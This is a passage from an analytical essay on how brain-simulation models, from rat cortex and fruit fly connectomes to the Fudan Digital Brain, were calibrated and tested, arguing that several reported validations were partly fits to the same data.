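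The Blue Brain Project, at the Swiss university EPFL, preferred measuring parameters to fitting them. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) simulated 0.29 cubic millimetres of young rat cortex, with about 31,000 neurons, from the area that handles touch. As *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* explains, an algorithm predicted the wiring from anatomical data, such as cell shapes and the density of each cell type. The team then adjusted the ion channels until each model neuron behaved like its type in single-cell recordings. They compared the finished circuit's activity with experiments on brain slices and live animals, and reported matching them "without parameter tuning".

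This is a good design, because the model was built from measurements of the parts and tested against measurements of the whole. But some of the checks were on the parts. *Data-Driven Modeling of Cholinergic Modulation of Neural Microcircuits*, which used a tissue model built by the same method, lists among its checks cell density, the number of synapses per connection, and the size and variability of synaptic responses. The synapse count is a weak test because Markram and colleagues had restricted synapse formation to biologically realistic numbers per connection, so a match mostly shows that the algorithm applied that restriction.

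The comparisons with live animals have the opposite problem. Javier DeFelipe, a co-author of the 2015 paper, noted in *Comments and General Discussion on “The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity and Size”* that some of the reproduced findings came from other cortical regions, adult animals and even other species. Nobody could have accidentally built those findings into a model of young rat cortex, but if the model can reproduce a result from an adult of another species, the result is probably common to many cortices. An emulation of a particular person therefore needs tests that an emulation of someone else would fail.

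In *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*, Isbister, Ecker and colleagues (2026) describe the successor, which has 4.2 million neurons and 13.2 billion synapses. They followed a rule they call compartmentalization, which forbids changing a parameter set from data at one biological level to improve the match at a higher level. For example, they set a synapse's strength from recordings of pairs of connected cells and would not alter it later to make the whole network fire more realistically.

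The rule left ten free parameters, all describing input from the rest of the brain. Nine set the strength of this input for different groups of neurons, and one set how noisy it was. The model needed this input because its first simulations produced no activity.

Isbister and colleagues set the nine strengths by matching spontaneous firing rates recorded in anaesthetised rats. Electrodes outside cells overestimate these rates by an unknown amount, because they are more likely to detect large and active neurons. The team therefore calibrated the model to ten fractions of the recorded rates, from 10 to 100 per cent. They repeated this for different noise levels and for different concentrations of calcium, which affects how reliably synapses transmit.

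### The whisker recordings

They then tested the calibrated versions on touch. They fed in spikes timed like those recorded in the thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the cortex, when an experimenter flicks a rat's whisker. They compared recordings from rats with how quickly each layer of the model cortex responded and how quickly the response died away. Of 72 combinations of settings, 21 passed.

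The 51 failures show that this was a demanding test, and that matching spontaneous activity had not guaranteed a realistic response to touch. But Isbister and colleagues analysed only the 21 versions that passed further, and chose one of them for their later experiments because it responded realistically both to whisker flicks and to an animal's active use of its whiskers. Because the whisker recordings had helped to select this version, they could no longer serve as an independent test of it.

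Isbister and colleagues say in their overview that they recreated five laboratory experiments and used two of them for calibration. In their discussion, they still count all five towards "strong model validation".

The compartmentalization rule also had exceptions. The sizes of simulated and measured synaptic responses had a correlation of 0.99 across 27 types of connection. But Isbister and colleagues explain that, because such data are sparse, their validation reused every source that had set the synaptic parameters. The correlation therefore measures how well the calibration worked. For the pathway from the thalamus to layer 5 of the cortex, they also filled a gap in the data with the larger of two similar pathways' strengths instead of the usual average, because of the firing rates that touch evoked at a later stage of modelling. This small adjustment let the response to touch influence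 a parameter that, under the rule, should already have been fixed.

Isbister and colleagues' argument about the overestimated firing rates has a similar weakness. The versions of the model calibrated to between 10 and 50 per cent of the recorded rates responded most realistically to touch, and they point out that 30 per cent, the middle of that range, agrees with two other estimates of the bias. One estimate is good evidence because it rests on recordings made by a different technique. The other came from a study that used the same model, so its agreement is weaker evidence.

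The remaining three experiments were not used to choose the settings. In the first, researchers had silenced layer 4 of a rodent's cortex with light while moving its whiskers, and found weaker responses in layers 2 and 3. The model reproduced this. In the second, researchers had activated one class of inhibitory neuron in mouse visual cortex and measured how other cells responded to contrast. The model reproduced the main effects, but none of its cells in a second inhibitory class were reliably tuned, whereas the original study had found some that were.

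The third experiment had measured how inhibitory neurons in a slice of tissue encode signals from other cells. Stimulating ten cells was enough in the slice, while the model showed clear signals with 1,000. Isbister and colleagues had expected a large difference because they simulated conditions in a living animal, and they present the result as a prediction. That is reasonable, but the comparison hardly tests the model, because neither agreement nor disagreement would have counted against it.

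### A rewired cortex with the same firing rates

One of Isbister and colleagues' experiments shows that calibration can hide a difference in wiring. They built a second version of the wiring in which inhibitory neurons connect to their targets more selectively, as electron microscopy had shown in mice. This changed the firing rates, but the team restored the same target rates by recalibrating the outside input.

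The two versions had indistinguishable spontaneous firing rates but responded differently to input from the thalamus. With the new wiring, layers 2 and 3 responded much more strongly, layers 5 and 6 slightly more weakly, and every layer responded later. The input parameters had compensated for the change in wiring only in the condition used for calibration.

The calibration also carried over imperfectly to a larger piece of tissue. Isbister and colleagues had set the inputs using seven columns of cortex, then used the same inputs in all eight subregions at five target firing rates. Four of the simulations were stable. The fifth, at 30 per cent of the recorded rates, produced bursts across the whole network, which they compare to epilepsy. They had used this same setting for their detailed experiments on the smaller model.

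They interpret the bursts as a prediction that real cortex cannot sustain higher rates. The bursts could equally mean that the calibration didn't generalise. Neurons in the larger simulation had 45 per cent more synapses on average, but the artificial input that stood in for missing connections stayed the same, so some excess activity was to be expected. Recordings of how close real cortex comes to bursting would help decide between the two interpretations.

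### How a test set became a calibration set

The change from testing to fitting is clearer in the Allen Institute's model of the mouse's primary visual cortex, because one paper reports the numbers at each stage. *Building and simulating a biophysically detailed network model* (Billeh, Gratiy and colleagues, 2018) describes a version with about 230,000 neurons, about 51,000 of them with detailed shapes and ion channels. According to Isbister and colleagues, the team adjusted the model's connections to match recorded firing rates. The version Billeh and colleagues published in 2020 responded realistically to drifting stripes, with cells that preferred particular orientations and directions. They did not compare it with local field potentials, the slow voltage changes that electrodes pick up from currents in many nearby cells.

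Rimehaug, Stasik and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering circuit mechanisms of current sinks and sources with biophysical simulations*, made that comparison using recordings from mice that saw a bright flash. They used the field potentials to calculate a map of where current flowed into and out of cells, at each depth of the cortex and each moment after the flash. They extracted a typical map from 44 mice and measured how far the model's map was from it, on a scale where the least typical mouse's distance is 1.

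| Version of the model | What Rimehaug and colleagues adjusted | Distance from the typical map |
|---|---|---|
| Original | nothing | 1.84 |
| Intermediate | strengths of connections within the cortex, to match firing rates | 1.26 |
| Final | input from a higher visual area, and the position of some synapses, to match the map as well | 0.41 |

The original model was further from the typical map than any real mouse. Its firing rates were also too high, so Rimehaug and colleagues first corrected those by multiplying connection strengths by factors between 0.2 and 2.5, until the firing rates of every group of neurons fell within the range seen in mice. At this point the field recordings were an excellent test, because they came from the same electrodes and flashes as the firing rates but no one had used them in the adjustment. The model failed this test, with a value of 1.26.

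The failure revealed that the model lacked input from higher visual areas, which send signals back to the primary visual cortex. The intermediate version could produce realistic firing rates without this input, so a team that looked only at firing rates would have had no reason to suspect it was missing.

Rimehaug and colleagues found that the two signals depend on different features of the circuit. Changing the strengths of synapses altered the firing rates with little effect on the pattern of currents. Moving synapses along a cell often did the reverse. When they put all the excitatory synapses of one group of layer 4 cells on the lower branches, those cells' contribution to the pattern of currents roughly doubled, while their firing rate hardly changed. They note that the separation is neither perfect nor universal.

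They then added the missing feedback, using spikes recorded from a higher visual area during the same experiments. They reduced the strength of this input and of some other connections until the firing rates were realistic again. One pair of currents was too strong, so they also restricted where some synapses could sit on layer 6 cells. The distance fell to 0.41, well within the range of real mice.

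There were good reasons to add the feedback. Anatomy shows that the connection exists, and the higher areas were most active at about the time when the missing currents appeared. But adjusting the model to match the field recordings made them calibration data. Rimehaug and colleagues call the result "this validated model", though the improvement from 1.26 to 0.41 shows mainly that the model could match the map once they had adjusted it to do so, and the earlier failure at 1.26 was more informative.

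They checked the final version against the drifting stripes again, and it was still tuned to orientation and direction. The original model already had this tuning, so the check showed that the changes had not broken it, but not that the feedback was right. A better test would be to silence the feedback 60 milliseconds after the flash. They predict that current would then enter the cells in a region of layer 4 where it normally leaves them.

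Rimehaug and colleagues acknowledge that other settings could probably match the same data. They did not search for other settings because simulating one second of activity took about 90 minutes on 384 processor cores.

Researchers emulating a person's brain could follow the same steps in good faith. They could calibrate the emulation to her choices, test it on her value signals, find a mismatch and trace it to a missing input. They would be right to repair the model, but they would then need other recordings to test it, which they would have only if they had held some back from the start.

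### One free parameter in a whole fly brain

With fruit flies, researchers can check a model's predictions by running new experiments. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, using a model of 127,400 neurons in an adult fly's brain. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, fires when its voltage reaches a threshold, and otherwise drifts back to rest. The wiring came from a fly connectome, and another team's software had predicted whether each neuron excites or inhibits others. The electrical constants came from earlier studies of flies.

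Only one number remained free, the voltage change that a single synapse causes. Shiu and colleagues set it at 0.275 millivolts so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second would drive a motor neuron called MN9 to about 80 per cent of its maximum. MN9 lifts the base of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, so the team had calibrated the whole-brain model on one fact about the response to sugar.

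To check that the wiring mattered, the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths. The real wiring activated MN9 in every simulation, and the shuffled wiring did so in only 1 of 100. The real wiring may have had some advantage, since they had chosen the free parameter so that it gave a strong response.

Their largest test was a screen of 106 cell types. In the model, stimulating 11 of them made MN9 fire. The team then used light to activate each type in living flies. Ten of those 11 types made flies extend the base of the proboscis, as did 4 of the 95 types for which the model had predicted no response. The model's predictions were therefore correct for 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent.

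The baseline for that percentage is 87 per cent, because only 14 of the 106 types had any effect in real flies, and answering "no" every time would have been right for the other 92. More impressively, the model found 10 of the 14 with a single false alarm.

Other tests were harder to pass by predicting no effect. The model predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e would suppress feeding, although earlier research had suggested that they attract flies to low concentrations of salt. It also predicted that even strong activation of these neurons would not stop a fly from responding to very concentrated sugar, whereas activating bitter-sensing neurons would. Experiments confirmed both predictions.

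Shiu and colleagues also tested the model on a separate circuit, which makes a fly clean its antennae. They had set the free parameter using the feeding circuit, so grooming was a more independent test. Two groups of touch neurons connect directly to a cell called aBN1, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. In the model, only the first group strongly activated aBN1, though the synapse counts might suggest that both would. Recordings from flies showed the same result as the model.

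Shiu and colleagues could compare 164 predictions with experiments, and 91 per cent were correct. Without the large screen, the figure was 84 per cent. Changing the free parameter by 30 per cent in either direction lowered the accuracy to between 85 and 88 per cent, so the results didn't depend heavily on its exact value. The assumption that the transmitter glutamate is always inhibitory mattered more, although nobody had counted it as a free parameter. In flies, glutamate can either excite or inhibit neurons. When Shiu and colleagues made it excitatory in the model, bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding, and the false alarm rate in the screen rose from 1 to 16 per cent.

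Every neuron in the model is silent until stimulated, so inhibiting a resting neuron has no effect. That probably explains why the model missed the role of an inhibitory cell called Phantom. It also missed the role of a cell called Usnea, which seems to act through neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the model leaves out.

The model also has no internal state, so it can't represent hunger. It predicts which neurons drive or block feeding movements when the fly encounters a given taste, but not whether the fly would want sugar less after a meal. For someone interested in motivation, this is a serious gap, and a higher score on the same 164 predictions would not fill it.

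### Training on a task and testing on recordings

Lappalainen and colleagues kept the data for fitting and the data for testing further apart. They used no neural recordings when training their fifty networks to detect motion or when choosing the ten they examined most closely.

The separation let the team see what the task had left undetermined. In real flies, a neuron type called T4c responds to upward motion. The fifty networks fell into three clusters according to whether their T4c cells preferred upward motion (average task error 5.297), preferred downward motion (5.316) or had no preference (5.357). The error was less than half of one per cent lower in the cluster with the correct preference than in the one with the opposite preference, so if the team had trained a single network and stopped when it performed well, they could easily have got the direction backwards.

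The networks that preferred downward motion also had reversed responses in Mi4 and Mi9, two cell types that feed into T4c. One of these should respond to brightening and the other to darkening. Lappalainen and colleagues found that a measurement of T4c alone was enough to identify the cluster of networks in which all three cell types responded correctly. Modellers can therefore use the T4c recording to choose between candidate models and still have the Mi4 and Mi9 recordings to test that choice.

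A modeller of a person might do something similar with a small part of the value recordings, but would first need a set of candidate emulations with different motives. A single calibration run does not provide such a set.

### Where Eon Systems' 91 per cent came from

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a neurotechnology company in San Francisco, announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. A video showed a simulated fly walking to food, stopping to clean itself and starting to eat. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, wrote that the fly had "91% behavior accuracy" using only the connections between neurons, the strengths of those connections, a map of which neurons excite or inhibit others, and a simple model of the neuron.

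Andregg gave no source for the number, but it almost certainly comes from Shiu and colleagues' paper, where it is the share of 164 predictions that agreed with experiments. Andregg named Shiu's 2024 model as the basis of the fly's brain, and Philip Shiu is now Eon's head of engineering. Most of the predictions concerned whether activating a type of neuron would make a fly extend its proboscis. The model had no body, and the comparisons with experiments did not measure how closely a simulated fly's walking or foraging resembles a real fly's.

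The embodied fly also contains parts that were not in the 2024 model. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the walking comes from controllers trained to imitate real flies. A few neurons in the brain model determine when these controllers make the fly turn, speed up or groom. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body, and describes such choices as somewhat arbitrary. The brain receives visual signals, but they are "somewhat 'decorative'" because they hardly affect what the fly does.

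This makes the video hard to interpret as evidence about the brain. If a trained controller can walk by itself, realistic walking reveals little about the wiring that steers it. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes an experiment that illustrates the problem. Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington got a simulated fly to walk by connecting its body to the connectome of a nematode worm, which has about 300 neurons, and training an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements.

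Srinivas Turaga, one of Lappalainen's co-authors, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. He added that Eon had not published enough detail to tell whether its model was more accurate than a random network. Shiu partly agreed, saying the result was not a full copy of a fly and he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Eon had also written that the work did not prove that structure alone could recover a fly's full range of behaviour.

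The obvious control is to replace the fly's brain with a shuffled one, keep the body and controllers, and see which behaviours remain. Shiu and colleagues ran the equivalent control for the feeding circuit in 2024, with a clear result. Until someone does it for the embodied fly, the 91 per cent figure is evidence only for the earlier model. The same control would suit a human emulation with a trained voice or body. If the emulation still talks convincingly about what it wants when its brain model is replaced with someone else's, its conversation is no evidence that it has preserved a person's motives.

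### Synthetic brains with a known answer

Modellers can check an emulation of a real brain only against what somebody measured. With a synthetic brain, like the simulated networks that Qian and colleagues used, they can compare their reconstruction with the original in every detail, including neurons that nobody recorded. Carboncopies uses this approach in its Brain Emulation Challenge, where contestants get data from simulated neural tissue and try to rebuild a circuit that the organisers already know.

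Lappalainen and colleagues used synthetic networks to find out when their method should work. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, then copied each network's wiring, without the strengths of its connections, and trained the copy on the same task. When only 10 per cent of the possible connections existed, individual neurons in the copy responded much like their counterparts in the original, with a median correlation of 0.85. The correlation fell to 0.38 when 80 per cent existed. Giving the copy even noisy measurements of connection strength raised the correlation above 0.9 in both cases.

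In the densely connected networks, many of the copies' neurons behaved quite differently from the originals, even though the copies had learned the same task with the same wiring. Experiments on real flies could not have shown this. Real brains are sparsely connected, which is encouraging, but a digit classifier is much simpler than a brain.

A challenge of this kind could also cover motivation. The organisers could release only recordings made after meals and ask contestants what the synthetic brain would choose when hungry. A confident answer would reveal a fault in the contestant's method without harming anyone.

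Success on synthetic data deserves some caution, though. Druckmann and colleagues, who worked on fitting single-neuron models, pointed out that recovering a target generated by a model is easier than fitting real data, because a perfect solution is known to exist. If the search ends with a mismatch, the modellers know to keep looking. With a real neuron, a mismatch might mean either that the search failed or that no parameter setting would make the model match the cell.

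The difference also affects predictions. Suppose a woman values a snack at its taste plus twice her hunger, but the effect of hunger stops growing at 1, when her hunger reaches 0.5. The modellers assume that the effect keeps rising in a straight line, and a gain of 2 fits their recordings perfectly because her hunger was between 0 and 0.5 in all of them. For a snack with a taste of 2, the emulation predicts a value of 4 when her hunger is 1, while the true value is 3. Given a choice between that snack and a film worth 3.5, the emulation would take the snack and the woman would take the film.

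If the modellers had practised on a synthetic woman built from their own straight-line equation, they would have recovered the gain and predicted her choice. This would have tested their search and their recordings, but not the equation. A method that fails even when its equations are correct is unlikely to do better on a real brain. Organisers can make such a test more realistic by building the synthetic brain with processes that the contestants' models leave out, such as the neuropeptide signalling missing from Shiu and colleagues' fly model.

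## What happens when a model is fitted to one person's brain scans?

The closest real counterpart to the woman and her snacks is probably the Digital Brain, built at Fudan University in Shanghai. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, Lu, Du and colleagues (2024) describe a simulation with 86 billion neurons, roughly the number in a human brain, which they adjusted to match scans of Jianfeng Feng, the paper's corresponding author. They then used it to predict how pleasant he had found 30 pictures, and its predictions agreed moderately well with his ratings. This is weak evidence that the model had captured his tastes, because it had already received recordings of his brain responding to the same pictures.

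### What comes from the scans and what doesn't

Lu and colleagues divided Feng's brain into 23,863 cubes, called voxels, each 3 millimetres wide. They gave each voxel neurons in proportion to its grey matter, as measured by a structural scan. They used diffusion imaging, which follows the movement of water along nerve fibres, to set how likely the neurons in one voxel were to connect to those in another.

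The finer details came from other sources. Every voxel in the cortex has a circuit based on the primary visual cortex of a cat, so Feng's simulated prefrontal cortex has the same internal layout as his simulated visual cortex. The model leaves out learning, delays at synapses, and many receptors and ion channels. It has as many neurons as a human brain, but none of them copies a particular neuron in Feng's brain. It falls far short of an emulation by Zanichelli and colleagues' standard, but it has the same problem of unknown parameters that an emulation would.

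The main unknown is the strength of each of the model's 47.8 trillion synapses, which are far too many to set one by one from a scan. Lu and colleagues therefore assumed that the synaptic strengths of neurons of the same type in the same voxel follow a common distribution, and estimated only the parameters of each distribution. They estimated these in a smaller version of the model with 200 million neurons, then used them to set the synaptic strengths in the full version.

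### Data assimilation, step by step

Weather forecasters use data assimilation to keep a model of the atmosphere close to the real one. They run the model forward a few hours, compare it with new measurements, correct it, and run it forward again. Lu and colleagues did the same with brain scans, using a method called an ensemble Kalman filter:

1. Start many copies of the model, with slightly different activity and parameters.
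2. Run each copy forward by 0.8 seconds, the time between one scan and the next.
3. Use a forward model to turn each copy's firing rates into a predicted BOLD signal for every voxel.
4. Compare the predictions with the real scan, and correct each copy's activity and parameters.
5. Blend the corrections suggested by different voxels, and go back to step 2.

The correction in step 4 depends on how the copies differ. Let $x$ be some quantity in one copy, such as a synaptic strength, $\hat{y}$ the signal that the copy predicts for a voxel, and $y$ the signal in the scan. For a single voxel, and leaving out a random term that the filter adds, the correction is

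$$x_{\text{new}} = x + K(y - \hat{y}), \qquad K = \frac{\text{cov}(x, \hat{y})}{\text{var}(\hat{y}) + r}$$

The covariance and variance are taken across the copies, and $r$ is the variance of the scanner's noise.

Suppose the copies' predictions have a variance of 3 and the noise has a variance of 1. One copy predicts a signal of 0.4, and the scan shows 0.8. When $x$ is the predicted signal itself, its covariance with $\hat{y}$ is the variance of the predictions, so $K = 3/4$ and the filter moves the signal from 0.4 to 0.7. When $x$ is a synaptic strength whose covariance with $\hat{y}$ is 2, $K = 1/2$ and the filter raises the strength by 0.2, because copies with stronger synapses tended to predict higher signals.

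The filter produces a new estimate at every scan, whereas the calibration loop for the sixty snacks ended with one set of parameters for all the recordings. Lu and colleagues then reran the model, changing its synaptic strengths during the recording to follow these estimates.

### Why 0.93 is a fit

The resting scan consisted of 400 images, taken over a little more than five minutes while Feng lay in the scanner without a task. The simulated and recorded signals had an average correlation of 0.93 across all voxels. Lu and colleagues had adjusted the model to this recording throughout, so the figure measures how well the filter follows the data it was given.

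Even a perfect emulation would do badly on this measure if it ran on its own. If Feng had been scanned again the next day, his spontaneous activity would have risen and fallen at different moments, and the two recordings would hardly have correlated second by second. A model can match the timing of a particular resting scan only by following the recording from that scan.

The simulated signals also lagged slightly behind the real ones. Lu and colleagues compared the two at a delay of two images, or 1.6 seconds, because this gave the highest average correlation at rest. They kept the same delay for the picture task, which was good practice because choosing a new one would have given the task results a further advantage.

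### A brain that could not see the pictures

In the task, Feng looked at each picture for three seconds and then rated how pleasant it felt, from 0 to 10. Lu and colleagues had no suitable model for turning a picture into activity in the Digital Brain's visual cortex, so they used Feng's own activity. They applied the filter to the recording of his primary visual cortex during the task, and estimated the electric currents that would make the simulated visual cortex follow it. They then injected these currents and let the activity spread through the rest of the model, with the synaptic settings from the resting scan.

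The results can be sorted by what the model had already received.

| Result | Correlation with Feng's data | What the model had already received |
|---|---|---|
| Whole brain at rest | 0.93 | the same signals |
| Primary visual cortex in the task | over 0.98 | the same signals |
| Whole brain in the task | 0.53 | visual signals from the same run |
| Cerebellum in the task | 0.79 | visual signals from the same run |
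| Subcortex in the task | 0.37 | visual signals from the same run |
| Brainstem in the task | 0.35 | visual signals from the same run |
| Ratings of 30 pictures | 0.575 | visual signals from the same run, and probably the ratings |

The first two rows are fits. The next four are partial tests, since Lu and colleagues did not adjust the model to the task signals in most of these regions, so it could have got them wrong. But the model received a signal from the same brain at the same moments, and signals in different parts of a brain are never independent. Many regions respond when a picture appears, and breathing, head movement and changes in alertness affect the blood-oxygen signal in many places at once. A model that only passed the visual signal on to every other region might therefore match their signals fairly well.

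The results are weakest in the regions that matter most for studying motives. The subcortex includes the ventral striatum, where value signals appear consistently in Bartra and colleagues' studies, and the brainstem includes the dopamine neurons of the midbrain. The averages of 0.37 and 0.35 also cover many other structures, and Lu and colleagues do not report a separate test of a value signal.

Lu and colleagues found that the match was better in regions with more connections to the visual cortex, with a correlation of 0.678. They suggest that the brain's architecture may drive the spread of signals in the model. This is plausible, but regions strongly connected to the real visual cortex are also likely to have signals similar to its own, so a crude model that copied the signal along the same connections would probably show this pattern too.

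### The missing comparison

The results need a baseline without a simulated brain. Lu and colleagues could take the recorded signal from Feng's visual cortex, shift it by a fixed delay, and correlate it directly with the recorded signal from every other region. If the average correlation were 0.2, the simulation would be adding a great deal, but if it were 0.5, simulating 86 billion neurons would add almost nothing beyond a copy of the input. The published paper does not report this comparison.

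The nearest substitute comes from the same group. In *Imitating and exploring the human brain's resting and task-performing states*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used a related model with up to 20 billion neurons and no cerebellum, and tested the effects of changing its wiring. For the resting state, they fitted only the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex, and let its activity drive the rest of the model. The average correlation over all voxels was 0.624. The two models differ in other ways too, but 0.624 is a much better guide than 0.93 to how well such a model does in unfitted regions.

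They then replaced the model's long-range connections, a few at a time, with connections to neighbouring voxels. The match at rest got steadily worse, which is evidence that the fibre map contributes to it. According to the paper's summary, rewiring also reduced the match during tasks, although one sentence in the results states the opposite, apparently by mistake. This control can't show that the map needed to be Feng's. Testing that would require using another person's map with Feng's recordings.

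A second experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that a visual signal spreads through realistic pathways. Lu, Zeng and colleagues cut the connections from the primary visual cortex to the two main streams of visual processing. The match in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, fell from 0.493 to 0.408, while the match over the whole brain hardly changed. Signals may have reached other regions through the remaining connections. Much of the whole-brain match may also come from fluctuations that most regions share, and so not depend on the visual pathways. A baseline without a simulated brain would help settle this.

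They also tried adding more recorded regions as inputs. In a version with a billion neurons, the average resting correlation was 0.488 with the thalamus as the only input and 0.668 when regions that monitor the state of the body were added. They treat the rise as support for the theory that resting activity reflects the body's internal state, and report that using a region at the side of the frontal lobes instead did not have this benefit. But the version with more inputs had received more of the data it was supposed to match, so some improvement was likely.

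One of the added inputs was the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. If modellers used these inputs for a task about value, they would be feeding in one of the main value signals, so a match in that region would no longer test the model.

### Predicting how pleasant Feng found the pictures

Lu and colleagues used the simulated brain activity to predict Feng's ratings of the pictures. They first estimated how strongly each voxel responded to each picture, both in his scans and in the simulation. They then fitted a linear regression that predicted his ratings from the responses in his scans, using LASSO, which gives most voxels a weight of zero. When they applied the same weights to the simulated responses, the correlation between the predicted and actual ratings was 0.575, so the predictions accounted for about a third of the variation.

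The weights therefore came from Feng's real brain. Lu and colleagues appear to have trained the regression on all 30 ratings and then predicted the same 30. The published paper mentions only 30 trials in total, and neither it nor the supplement to its preprint describes separate trials for training.

In an early version of the preprint, Lu, Du and colleagues (2022) described a stricter procedure. Three people rated 17 pictures each, and the regression predicted each of the 51 ratings after training on the other 50. The predictions correlated with the actual ratings at 0.58. They may have used this leave-one-out procedure again for Feng, but they don't mention it in the published description.

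A regression that trains and predicts on the same trials can fit pure noise, as it did for the patch of brain that didn't respond to snacks. If Feng's 30 ratings had been random, a regression with a constant and ten voxels chosen in advance would typically reach a correlation of about 0.59. LASSO could reach a higher one because it can choose its voxels from thousands.

These meaningless weights could then carry over to the simulation. Lu and colleagues had made the simulated visual cortex follow the real one on these same trials, with a correlation above 0.98, including whatever was accidental about Feng's brain activity that day. If the regression had used visual voxels to match the random ratings, it would get almost the same responses from the simulated voxels and predict almost the same ratings, so the Digital Brain would appear to contain information about ratings drawn from a hat.

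There is no evidence that the real result arose this way. Lu and colleagues could check by shuffling the ratings between pictures, retraining the regression and predicting the shuffled ratings from the simulation. If the correlation were usually near zero, overfitting would be unlikely to explain the real correlation of 0.575.

The uncertainty is also larger than the paper reports. Lu and colleagues give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.435 to 0.688, but the ordinary 95 per cent interval for a correlation of 0.575 with 30 trials runs from about 0.27 to 0.77. Their interval matches a range of one standard error on either side, which would normally give about 68 per cent confidence. Their interval for the link between connections and regional match has the same mistake. The interval of 0.27 to 0.77 still excludes zero, but it is compatible with both a weak and a strong relationship, even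 before considering whether the regression was fitted using the ratings.

Even if a proper test on new trials also gave 0.575, the regression might be predicting the ratings from Feng's recorded visual response, since pleasant pictures often look different from dull ones. Lu and colleagues could test this by training a second regression on the recorded visual signal alone. If it predicted the ratings equally well, the simulated brain would have contributed nothing to the prediction.

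It would also help to know how other people rated the same pictures. Most people prefer a beach to a car park, so a model of an average person might predict Feng's ratings quite well. To show that the Digital Brain had captured his own tastes, its predictions would have to match his ratings better than they match a stranger's, particularly for pictures that the two people rated differently.

A more basic limitation for brain emulation is that Lu and colleagues would have to scan Feng while he looked at a new picture before they could predict his rating of it. An emulation of a dead woman would have to respond to things she never saw, with no recording of her visual cortex available as input. Lu and colleagues present the task as a step towards modelling perception and thought, and they say that the fit to BOLD signals provides only limited validation of the model's value for neuroscience.

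### Does the model resemble its own person more than other people?

With only one subject, nobody can tell which parts of a match are specific to him. In *Competitive interactions shape mammalian brain network dynamics and computation*, Luppi, Sanz Perl and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate model to each of 100 people, as well as to macaques and mice. Their models are much simpler than the Digital Brain. They represent each brain region as a single oscillator, a unit whose activity tends to rise and fall rhythmically, and the connections between regions start from the person's own diffusion scan.

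Luppi and colleagues fitted the models to functional connectivity, the table of correlations between different regions' activity over time. They adjusted each connection separately, whereas many earlier studies adjusted one number that strengthened or weakened all connections together. If regions A and B have a correlation of 0.6 in a woman's scan but only 0.4 in her model, the algorithm slightly strengthens the connection between them. It makes a similar adjustment for every other anatomically connected pair, runs the model again, and repeats the process until the match stops improving. It also tries to match correlations between one region's activity and another's a moment later.

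The algorithm could not add connections that were missing from the anatomical map, but it still had as many adjustable numbers as the map had connections.

Luppi and colleagues compared models that allowed only positive connections between brain regions with models that also allowed negative, or competitive, ones, where more activity in one region reduces activity in another. Allowing negative connections raised the correlation between model and data from 0.42 to 0.87 for the average human connectivity table, and from an average of 0.51 to 0.74 for individuals. About a quarter of the connections in the human models became negative.

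This is a large improvement, but allowing negative connections also lets a model produce more patterns. Luppi and colleagues point out that they widened the range of existing parameters without adding any. By Roberts and Pashler's standard, a wider range still makes a good fit less surprising.

They then compared every model with every person's scan, measuring its similarity to the person it was fitted to ("self–self") and to everybody else ("self–other"). The average gap between the two was 0.16 for models with only positive connections and 0.31 for models that also had competitive ones. Combined with the individual fits, these gaps imply that the average match to other people rose too, from about 0.35 to 0.43. Luppi and colleagues conclude that the models with competitive connections are more general and also more specific to the individual.

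A test of an emulation's motives should include comparing the model with other people. But in this comparison, the self-to-self values measure how well each model matched the same scan the algorithm had fitted it to. The algorithm hadn't fitted the model to anyone else's scan, so the model was almost bound to match its own person better.

A model that simply memorised a woman's connectivity table would match her scan perfectly, with a correlation of 1. If two women's tables typically have a correlation of 0.5, the model would match other women's tables at 0.5, leaving a gap of 0.5. If two scans of the same person typically have a correlation of 0.7, testing the model on a scan of her from another day would shrink the gap to 0.2. That 0.2 reflects something lasting about her, and the other 0.3 came from noise or her state on the day of the first scan.

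The rise in self-to-other similarity doesn't fully answer this objection. Luppi and colleagues correctly argue that it would not occur if the models were learning only each person's noise. Fitting a model more closely to one person's scan captures features that all human brains share, which accounts for some of the improvement, but it also captures features specific to that person and that day. The gap therefore still mixes lasting individual differences with noise.

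The animal results suggest how much of the gap comes from fitting. The macaque models all started from the same wiring map, as did the mouse models, rather than from each animal's own anatomy. Any differences between models within a species must therefore have come from the scans used to fit them or from chance in the simulations. Yet the gaps were 0.41 for macaques and 0.47 for mice, both larger than the human gap.

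A fairer test would fit each model to one scan and compare it with another scan of the same individual and with scans of others. Luppi and colleagues had 19 macaque scans from 10 animals, so they could try this with at least some of the animals. Modellers could test an emulation of a person's motives in the same way, by fitting it to a woman's value signals from one day and checking whether it predicts her signals on another day better than it predicts her sister's.

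Luppi and colleagues also tested properties that they had not fitted directly. In the models with only positive connections, the synchrony between regions varied more over time than it does in real brains. In the other models, the variation was closer to the real level, and the patterns of activity were more like those found in studies of tasks such as attention and movement. These are better tests than the connectivity match, though any model that reproduces the correlations between regions is already more likely to do well on them. They also concern features that people share, so they provide little evidence about whether one person's model preserves what is distinctive about her.

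### Fitting the same person twice

If a model's parameters describe a person, fitting the model to two scans of that person should give similar parameter values. Domhof, Eickhoff and Popovych (2022) examined this in *Reliability and subject specificity of personalized whole-brain dynamical models*. The reliability of the fitted parameters ranged from "poor" to "good", depending on how they set up the models. Models with more personalised components generally had more reliable parameters, but more complex models had no clear advantage.

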